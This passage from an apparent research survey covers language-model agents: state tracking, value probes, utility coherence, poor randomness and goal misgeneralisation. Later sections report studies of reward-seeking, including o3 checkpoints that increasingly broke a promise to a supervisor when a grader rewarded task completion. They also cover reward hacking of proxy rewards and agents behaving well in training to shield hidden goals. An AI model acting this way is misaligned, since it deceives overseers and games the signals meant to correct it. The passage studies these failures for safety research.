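| k = 7 | 14B | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The difficulty of long counting therefore reappeared, and larger models did not overcome it at 24 steps. At 16 steps the largest model looks better on two of the counters, but each figure comes from a single training run. The figures are also only a lower limit on what the networks could represent, since longer fine-tuning might have improved them.

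PPO again did better than a simple REINFORCE-style method on an easy task, a simulated workflow in which the agent has to reach a final stage and stay there. PPO made progress on this task, and the simple method made none. On the k = 5 counter with 8 steps, the simple method made the model worse, and PPO showed no upward trend in 300 rounds of training.

For k = 7 with 80% of the steps under the agent's control, Allchin first computed the best score available to an agent that remembers only the last few symbols, which was 0.71 for one symbol and 0.96 for four. All six training runs plateaued for a time between 0.47 and 0.68. Five later climbed to about the oracle's level, but none stayed there. Four of the five fell to 0.13, which is worse than random play, and the other returned to the plateau.

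The finding that small agents can earn high reward without encoding the state did not reappear in language models. Reproducing it would have required an agent that earned high reward while the probe scored at chance, but the probe was never at chance when reward was learnable. On the k = 7 counter, it scored 0.87 before training, against 0.14 for guessing. A small agent starts with random weights and must learn to encode the state from reward, whereas a pretrained model already encodes much of it over short sequences. Over longer sequences, where the state was missing, no method raised the reward. The conditions for this failure never arose, so the port gives no reason to think that language models are immune to it.

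It is less clear what the untrained model "already holds". The prompt didn't indicate that a remainder mattered, and there are only 256 possible sequences of eight binary symbols, so the probe may have computed the remainder from an encoding of the recent symbols. Allchin ran a control for memorisation, but it doesn't fully settle whether the network or the probe computed the remainder.

The collapsed agents are more informative. In one of them, the probe still scored 0.78 although the agent earned 0.06 of the oracle's reward. As in the grid experiment by Luo's group, the information was available but the agent chose badly.

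The port is limited evidence about agents in use. Allchin worked alone, calls the port preliminary and keeps it out of his main claims. The models are small and two years old, and they were not allowed a chain of thought, which is the tool that matters most according to the theory. Anyone repeating the experiment with a reasoning model would have to look for the state in the written text as well as in the activations.

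### State tracking in current reasoning models

In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), the older models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral got much worse at tracking state after only two updates. GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 remained accurate, particularly with a chain of thought.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested models available in November 2026 on much longer tasks. Five people start in five rooms, pairs of them swap rooms up to 1,000 times, and the model must name everyone's final room. This is the five-object shuffle from Lu's hardest class. With reasoning and no tools, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five problems with 1,000 swaps. Two other models solved four, and the remaining five solved at most one. Because each model saw only five problems at this length,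 a model with a true success rate of about 55% could still get a perfect score.

The amount of reasoning grew with the task, as the theory predicts. Sonnet wrote a median of 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap at each length. An open 27-billion-parameter model correctly answered 3 of 100 questions about two consecutive shuffles without visible reasoning, and 96 of 100 with it. The theorem about fixed depth can't explain the failure on two shuffles, since a table with 14,400 entries covers every case. Lee found that the model usually repeated the latest shuffle as its answer.

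Other current results look much worse. Petty and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on their four levels. All did well on the first two levels, and all fell to chance on the third and fourth when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Lee ran three of these models on items from the same benchmark with a limit of 16,384 output tokens, and counted how many replies hit the limit:

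| Model and task | Input tokens | Correct (of 30) | Hit the limit | Correct with a code tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, third level | 32,000 | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| Opus 5.5, fourth level | 32,000 | 4 | 24 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, third level | 32,000 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, fourth level | 32,000 | 0 | 4 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, third level | 16,000 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, fourth level | 16,000 | 2 | 0 | 24 |

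On the third level, Opus got every item it finished right, so its score of 17 out of 30 reflects the output limit, not its memory. Sol and Luna finished most items but still got them wrong. Quadrupling the limit and asking for more effort raised their scores to at most 4 out of 30. Output limits explain some of the failures in Lee's runs, but a model with room to reason can still lose track of the hidden state.

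How much this matters for a coding agent depends on how often real programs require the harder levels. Petty and colleagues took Python functions from an existing benchmark and measured at how many steps a change to a variable could alter the final output. Such steps are few in the first two levels and common in the other two. The functions clustered at both extremes, which suggests that a substantial share of ordinary code needs the harder tracking when a model reads it without running it.

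### Keeping the state in a program

An agent with tools doesn't have to hold the state in its activations or its reasoning. When the models could write and run code (last column of the table), even Luna's score rose to at least 24 out of 30. Lee also had the language model read each swap and a simple program apply the swaps in order. Eight models solved every document with 1,000 swaps this way, including several that had solved none by reasoning. These eight evidently found the swaps easy to read, and their earlier errors came from combining them. The method also cut Sonnet's median time per document from 136 seconds to 10. Three small models did worse, since a single misread swap is enough to make the final answer wrong. Two of them solved three of the five documents, and the third solved at most one.

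Lee works for a company and has withheld part of the method, though the room-swap experiment is simple enough for others to repeat. The experiment is also an easy case for outside memory, because every event has a fixed form and someone can list all 120 arrangements in advance. But on 150 questions about the current state in long conversations, GPT-6.1 Terra scored lower with the program keeping track (0.860) than by itself (0.947).

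## From value to choice: maximising, consistency and randomness

An optimal agent in a POMDP takes the action with the highest value at its current belief. If an agent that follows this rule chooses badly, its belief or its values must be wrong, because its choice depends on nothing else. Nobody programmed a language model to follow this rule, so its activations could contain the right values while it chooses badly. When a coding agent deletes the wrong file, people often conclude that it misread the situation or misjudged the consequences, which assumes that it follows the rule.

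### Wrong choices with the right values

Luo and colleagues designed their grid experiment, described earlier, to look for such cases. The models had 24 moves to reach a goal. At each step, the prompt listed every cell seen so far and whether it was free or blocked, so the models did not have to remember the map. They had to name the next cell without explaining their choice.

The experimenters measured distance to the goal along the shortest path, counting unseen cells as free. Suppose the cell above the agent is blocked and the goal is two cells beyond it. After a move left or right, the goal is four moves away, and after a move down it is six. The experimenters' baseline ignored obstacles, so it would rank moving up first, because the blocked cell is only two moves from the goal. Where a known obstacle forced a detour, the linear probe ranked the moves correctly and the baseline did not.

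They repeated the experiment in WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent searches for a product that matches an instruction and earns a reward between 0 and 1 for its purchase. WebShop has no exact values, so they estimated the value of each candidate click by letting the model continue from it 40 times and averaging the final rewards. Given two products, a probe identified the one with the higher average about 80% of the time, though counting the words a product shares with the instruction is already a strong method in a shop.

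| Task and model | Both right | Only probe right | Only model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

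In the grid, the probe was right in almost every state where the model was wrong. Deliberate exploration probably doesn't explain these errors. Depending on the model, between 32.5% and 81.2% of runs contained a loop in which the agent alternated between the same two actions.

The WebShop figures probably overstate how often the models choose badly in ordinary shopping. The experimenters kept a page only if the model clicked on at least two different products across repeated samples, which excluded pages where its choice was stable. On the pages they kept, the models picked the better product only about half the time.

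### Did the probe find the values or compute them?

The probe's training data included the correct values, so it may have learned to compute something the network never computed. The network certainly encodes the map, because a second set of probes recovered the status of all 25 cells without error in 72% to 80% of states. A linear probe cannot search for a path, but on a small grid it might rank four moves by adding up enough features of the map. The experimenters compared their probes with simple heuristics, but a probe on an untrained network would have tested this possibility more directly. The worry is greater in WebShop, where the probe learned what the shop's scoring rewards from sampled purchases and the model had no such training.

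The debugging inference is wrong for language models if the network formed the right values and chose badly anyway. If the network only had the map, its bad choices came from missing or wrong values, and the inference holds in this case.

Luo and colleagues also intervened on the activations. Their first method added the smallest vector that changes the probe's reading by the desired amount, but this had little effect on the models' choices. Larger vectors in the same direction worked at some layers, but not in a consistent pattern across tasks.

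Their second method, Natural Value Transport, fits the relationship in the other direction. In the grid, they took pairs of prompts that differed in one cell, free in one prompt and blocked in the other. For each pair they recorded the change in the decoded values, Δv, and the change in the activations, Δh. They then found the matrix B that minimises

Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

where the second term discourages large weights. To favour a move, they added Bδv to the activations, which is the change that normally accompanies a change of δv in the values.

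A made-up network with two activations shows why the two methods can differ. Suppose x₁ = v + n and x₂ = n, where v is the value and n is irrelevant. The best probe computes x₁ − x₂, because subtracting removes n. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 adds ½ to x₁ and subtracts ½ from x₂. But when v rises by 1, x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ stays the same. If later layers respond to x₁ + x₂, the edit has no effect on them because it leaves that sum unchanged, while the rise in v increases the sum by 1.

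The learned transformation shifted choices towards the favoured action more consistently, mainly in later layers. Neither random directions of the same length nor a version with the pairing of values and activations shuffled reproduced the pattern. When the probe was used to pick the best action at each step and the transformation to push the model towards it, success in the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS, and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model. The average reward in WebShop rose by 0.03 to 0.09.

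These interventions only partly answer the objection. They show that activation changes associated with value can alter a choice, and that not every activation change does so. But adding an obstacle to the prompt changes the network's representation of the map as well as the values of the moves, so the edit might work by making the network represent an obstacle that isn't there. The experimenters reduced this risk by keeping only pairs in which the obstacle also changed the distance for another available move, and they don't claim that the edit isolates value.

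The improved success rates are even weaker evidence that the network had formed values. A path-finding program used in place of the probe to tell the controller which move to favour would probably also raise success. In the grid, the controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the valid move that the probe scored highest, which may explain some of the gain. A better test would train the probe on maps with short detours and test it on maps with long ones, where a probe that only combines features of the map would be more likely to fail.

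The experiment also gave the models little opportunity to reason, since the Qwen models have no separate reasoning mode and GPT-OSS ran at low reasoning effort. Okcu found that written reasoning nearly halved the loss from a similar gap, which suggests that an agent with a long chain of thought would do better.

### The axioms of expected utility

In these experiments, the researchers chose the values and tested whether the model followed them. Another approach is to start from the model's choices and test whether they maximise any set of values at all. If the reward can depend on everything about the situation, some reward function always fits the choices, as the earlier discussion of reward functions showed. The test is therefore informative only if the values are assigned to outcomes described in advance, such as "you receive $20".

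Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, list the four standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery that gives A with probability p, and C otherwise, to one that gives B with probability p, and C otherwise.

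For a finite set of outcomes, completeness and transitivity are enough to assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. With all four axioms, lotteries can be given utilities too, each equal to the average utility of the lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

People often violate independence. Many prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with the chances of winning divided by four. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000), and the second implies the opposite. Economists call this the common ratio effect, a version of the Allais paradox.

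*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains that a test of independence can mislead if the agent chooses with some randomness. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 for a certain $3,000 and 0.9 for an 80% chance of $4,000. In the second pair, where both probabilities are a quarter as large, the difference in utility shrinks from 0.1 to 0.025, so noise has more influence. The agent might take the $3,000 option 88% of the time in the first pair and 62% in the second. It would then show the paradoxical pattern, choosing the $3,000 option first and the $4,000 option second, in 33% of trials and the reverse in only 7%, although its underlying utilities satisfy independence. The same caution applies to language models because they usually sample their answers.

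Expected-utility theory can still be useful when an agent violates it slightly. According to *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025), an expected-utility function can approximate the preferences of an agent whose choices nearly satisfy independence. Predictions based on that function would then be roughly right, provided the violations are no larger outside the test than in it.

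### Do language models satisfy them?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put 500 outcomes to 23 language models, two at a time. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the experimenters asked each question in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome x that varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

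P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The function Φ is ½ when the means are equal and approaches 1 as x pulls ahead.

The larger models were more consistent. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, even when the model had to infer the probabilities, as with a future election. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

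Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the language models they tested have value systems that guide their decisions. Their evidence that the models' preferences are complete was that larger models answered more decisively. But an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between many outcomes, and a forced choice hides that indifference.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, showed how much this matters for one of the earlier paper's most striking results, that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a rating scale. It ranked the countries when the scale had no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair when one was available. The ranking may therefore come from the format of the question. GPT-4o may also have learned to give the neutral answer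 whenever a question sounds like a test for prejudice. The result doesn't make the model incoherent, since indifference between all countries satisfies the axioms.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, challenge the idea that a model's choices reflect a single ranking. They asked seven open models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one ranking plus noise of the same kind for every item, its choices should satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly all cases, the models violated this condition more than noise could explain, including when the experimenters kept the wording and order of the options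 fixed.

These violations are compatible with the low rate of cycles in the largest models, because a model that picks A over C only 60% of the time violates the condition without forming a cycle. The utilities fitted by Mazeika and colleagues can also violate it, because some outcomes may have noisier utilities than others. But those utilities cannot produce a cycle of majority choices, and Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in GPT-OSS-20B. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, this model usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

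Their explanation is that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on a different one each time. Majority voting can produce a cycle in the same way. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking. The effective number of rankings for the moral dilemmas ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But OLMo 3 7B also had an effective number of 4.9 when comparing city populations. A city has only one population, so the extra rankings there must reflect something other than values, perhaps different ways of guessing. Some of the rankings in the moral dilemmas may also reflect something other than values.

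Language models' price estimates give a similar result. If a person would pay $10 for a mug and $6 for a pen, they should accept $4 to swap the mug for the pen. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested relations like this in models' estimates of what a person would pay, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the estimates faithfully. Because these are judgments about other people, the finding is more relevant to using the models as advisers than to any preferences of their own.

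Tak and colleagues found that models satisfied the four axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model chose between gambles and certain payments almost exactly by expected value. It stopped gambling almost entirely when prompted to act afraid. A utility function that describes this model well under one prompt may therefore describe it badly under another.

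A language model's answer doesn't always follow from its written reasoning. In one transcript, a Qwen model had to choose between $20 and $30. It argued at length that it could not receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered "B", the $30.

### Preferences that do not motivate

Even a consistent ranking may have no influence on what a model does outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as competitions. If the model's text won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome near the top of that model's ranking or one near the bottom. An agent that maximised its fitted utility would have more reason to write well when the outcome was near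 the top.

A panel of other language models compared the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake. Texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval that included 50%. The models were able to write better, since texts won 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of a strong performance. Texts with a harmful outcome attached won 40.5% of the time against a version with no sponsor, so the stated outcome could affect the writing in some cases.

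A model might reasonably doubt that the sponsor exists, in which case better work would have no value, however the model ranked the outcomes. The same doubt applies to the original questionnaire, where no choice had consequences. The models might still work harder for outcomes they had reason to believe in, but the experiment gives no support for treating the fitted utilities as goals that guide an agent's work. It does not settle whether training gives models goals of another kind.

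### When the best policy is random

An agent with a correct belief state never needs to choose at random, since some action always has the highest value and the agent can break ties in any way. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in 1994 that an agent without memory, whose action depends only on its latest observation, may need to choose at random.

A corridor has three cells, with a reward of 1 in the middle cell. An agent starts at the left or right end with equal probability, and the two ends look alike. If the agent moves into a wall, it stays where it is. Each move after the first multiplies the reward by 0.9.

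A memoryless agent that always goes right succeeds at once from the left end and never succeeds from the right end, so its expected reward is 0.5. Always going left is no better. If the agent instead picks a direction at random each time, its expected reward V satisfies

V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V

which gives V ≈ 0.91. An agent that can remember one move does better still without any randomness. It goes right, and if that fails it goes left, for an expected reward of 0.95. In this example, randomness is a cheap substitute for memory.

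A language-model agent usually has its transcript, so it can remember that it just walked into a wall. The result becomes relevant when a program drops old text or sends each request with no history, because the model then has to act on the latest prompt alone. Randomness is also useful against an opponent who studies the agent's habits, even if the agent has a perfect memory.

### How well language models choose at random

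Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that language models are very bad at choosing evenly between options. This is surprising because a program already draws each token at random. To follow a random policy that chooses evenly between four options, the model only has to give each answer a probability of 25%.

In one test, a model guards four servers, A to D, and can inspect one per request. An attacker who knows how often the model inspects each server attacks the one it inspects least. Choosing each server with equal probability limits the attacker to a 75% success rate. The prompt told the model to do this, and the experimenters made 1,024 separate calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of calls and server D in 0.1%, so the attacker would succeed 99.9% of the time. The attacker would also succeed 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.5 Flash,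 and 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash.

The models failed on simpler requests too. Four models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, had to draw digits from 0 to 9, numbers between 0 and 1, and numbers from a normal distribution. In every case, statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the samples came from the stated distribution, with p-values below 10⁻⁴¹. Changing the temperature did not fix this, and neither did turning off the chain of thought. Without chain of thought, Qwen3 produced only 42 when asked for a random number from 1 to 100.

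Part of the bias appears to come from later training. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66% and another 31%, leaving under 3% for the other eight. Its base version, trained only to predict text, gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%. Gu and colleagues found a similar difference in the OLMo 3 models.

In the corridor, a bias of this size would remove much of the benefit of randomness. An agent that went right 95% of the time would need 20 moves on average to escape from the right-hand end. Its expected reward would fall from 0.91 to about 0.67.

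The models generally had the distributions right but lacked a source of randomness. When the prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with at least eight billion parameters converted it correctly into a random digit or a draw from a normal distribution. Running code also worked, but only if the program used a fresh random seed for each call. The models often left this out, so the environment kept returning the same results. Training can also shape the probabilities directly, as in a method described later that rewards agents for varying their trajectory length at random.

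Giving the model its earlier draws helped with even distributions, but the model then tended to avoid repeating recent choices. An attacker who saw the last few inspections could exploit that pattern.

These biases also complicate preference tests. An indifferent agent should split its forced choices evenly, but a language model may almost always choose the same option. Asking in both orders cancels a preference for the first option, but not a preference for a particular word or country name. Biased tie-breaking could therefore explain GPT-4o's ranking of countries. It wouldn't easily explain the reported trade of ten American lives for one Japanese life, because the model has a reason to choose when the numbers differ. Offering the neutral answer in a choice between ten lives and one would help show whether GPT-4o counts lives equally or just avoids the comparison.

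## Reward in training and the goals an agent ends up with

An optimal agent in a POMDP maximizes expected reward by definition, but in a trained network the reward only shaped the weights. Any goals the agent has after training may therefore match the reward function, or only something that correlated with high reward during training.

### What reward does to a network

In the simplest version of REINFORCE, the training program changes the weights w after each episode by

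Δw = α × G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here G is the episode's total reward and α is a small step size. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make action aₜ more probable after history hₜ. Reward affects the update only by scaling this gradient. If two reward functions give the same totals in every training episode, they produce exactly the same network, so training can't have taught the network which one its designers meant.

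Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, built an influential argument on this in 2022. He imagined a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. Turner concluded that trained agents will not, in general, be "reward optimizers" that care mainly about reward. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting the reward.

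Textbook theorems show that some learning algorithms converge to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A tabular agent in a gridworld can do that, but a robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself, and a language-model agent rarely sees the same long transcript twice. The theorems therefore contradict him less than they seem to.

A second objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward by reaching the only red object in the room, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly want food, company and other things that used to lead to it.

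Some readers objected that Turner had attacked a view few researchers held, because "the agent maximises reward" usually describes the learning algorithm and not the trained policy. A more damaging objection was that Turner had assumed a network early in training has no reasoning about reward for the updates to strengthen. That holds for a gridworld agent with random weights, but pretraining exposes a language model to text about rewards and graders before its first reinforcement learning update. If the model reasons about what a grader would like and then scores well, the update can strengthen that kind of reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

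The current debate is therefore more about which motivation training favours than about definitions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says that an agent that wants reward, an agent with a patchwork of learned habits and an agent with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all do well in training. The agent with the long-term goal might behave well so that training doesn't change that goal. A discussion of *Physics of RL*, which presents a toy model of this selection, suggests why varied training might favour the agent that wants reward. A habit of binning rubbish helps on one task, while working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them. This argument assumes that what the network learns on one task transfers to others.

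### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They used CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 for touching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, but was in a random reachable place in testing.

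The trained agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for.

A simple success rate would hide this result, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later rerun, trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and it got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline. The small difference may only be due to the trained agent being better at avoiding lava and monsters.

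When Langosco's group placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for the coin. The reward function was the same, but going right no longer always earned the reward. But an agent can also keep following a proxy that sometimes fails in training. In a maze game, the group trained an agent with cheese in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. It continued to use the location as a guide even when the training mazes scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, until that region became quite large.

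In another game the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

These results require a training environment varied enough to teach general skills, and a proxy that correlates with reward in training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common, and neither depends on the network being small. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, therefore define the failure without mentioning reinforcement learning. Under their definition, a model's goal misgeneralises if the model could easily do the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits a different task. This excludes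 models that stop working in the new setting, and it doesn't require the model to represent or want anything.

### What corresponds to the coin in language models

Shah and colleagues found an example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked dialogues in which it had to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every dialogue had exactly two unknowns. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned that it must ask a question before answering.

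This mistake has the same structure as the one in CoinRun, because the examples fit both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least once". But Gopher learned the rule from its prompt, with no reward and no change to its weights, and a current model would probably not make this particular mistake. The example is better evidence for the general claim about ambiguous training than for any claim about what reinforcement learning does to language models.

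A recent finding looks even closer to Langosco's result with keys. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on text gridworlds where it could see the whole map. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

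The gridworld agent overvalued keys because they were scarce in its training. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B was instead influenced by a general association between keys and progress in games. If so, the finding doesn't carry over, because the two agents behave similarly for different reasons. A developer then could not remove the language model's bias just by checking the balance of keys and chests in its reinforcement learning tasks.

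For a model trained heavily by reinforcement learning, the most worrying proxy goal is a high score from the grader, the program or model that scores its output. During training, getting a high score and doing what the developers want usually call for the same action. To tell which goal the model has learned, an experimenter has to test it where the two call for different actions, as researchers did in CoinRun by moving the coin away from the end of the level.

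Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing what models believe. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each to predict thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that graders reward some feature f while another party, such as the users, wants the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The measure is

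gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and users do not) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader does not)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The second party is necessary because a model that reads only about the grader's preference may infer that users share it. The method failed to identify whom a model had been trained to please in early experiments that lacked a second party. It succeeded with a second party on short Python tasks, for three models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership.

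They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that trained only capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
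|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In 14 coding tests of style features, such as single or double quotation marks, the gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow over the run. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to everything they read.

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about reward. However, these versions of o3 were never released, and the tests cover a narrow set of tasks. The invented documents may also have made one party more prominent in ways the researchers did not notice, although they tried to match length and tone.

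The result contradicts a strong reading of Turner's argument, that trained agents never act for the sake of reward, but it doesn't settle the claim he still defends. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect another aim. Turner's test also requires the model to interfere with the reward signal. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model led towards editing its own reward function did so in far fewer than 1% of trials.

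People who use these models every day also disagree about how much to infer from evidence of reward-seeking. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 exchange, one side holds that this evidence keeps accumulating across models. The other replies that an agent that sought reward in every conversation would be less trustworthy than the models people work with. Figures cited in *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* fit the second view. Reviewers confirmed reasoning about oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Both sides could be right if models seek reward mainly on tasks that resemble their training.

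### When a proxy reward is safe

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but a developer may also reward the wrong thing. For instance, a developer who wants working code may reward a coding agent for passing tests. Passing tests is then a proxy reward, and an agent exploits it by raising the proxy at the expense of the true reward, which many researchers call reward hacking.

Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 how rarely a proxy is completely safe. Let J(π) be the expected true reward of policy π, and J′(π) its expected proxy reward. The pair is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies π₁ and π₂ with

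J′(π₂) > J′(π₁) but J(π₂) < J(π₁).

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy increases the proxy reward but decreases the true one. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, every pair is provably hackable unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies as equal. If the set contains only finitely many policies, some pairs are unhackable without meeting either condition.

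Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug properly, write code that only satisfies the tests, or do nothing. The true rewards are 10, 2 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 10, 9 and 0. The proxy is safe over these three policies because it ranks them correctly. But suppose the agent can also choose among them at random. An agent that fixes half of its bugs and ignores the rest averages 5 on both rewards. If it switches to satisfying the tests every time, its proxy reward rises to 9 and its true reward falls to 2.

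The proof works because expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two linear functions increase in different directions, moving in some direction raises one and lowers the other. The proof also requires the set of policies to allow movement in that direction. A short list of policies may not allow it, so such a list can be safe.

A language model doesn't strictly meet the condition, because it has fewer weights than there are possible transcripts and so can't represent every policy. But the same reasoning applies to its weights. Wherever the gradients of J and J′ with respect to the weights are nonzero and point in different directions, some small change to the weights raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. It would be surprising if a proxy for a complex task avoided this everywhere, so the result should carry over to language models.

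The theorem does not establish whether training will produce such a change. In the example, fixing every bug is still the policy with the highest proxy reward, and an agent trained for long enough might learn it.

### Faulty rewards in gridworlds and in language models

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small games that DeepMind researchers published in 2017, the agent observes a reward, and a hidden score measures how well it does what the designer wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote the games as text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them.

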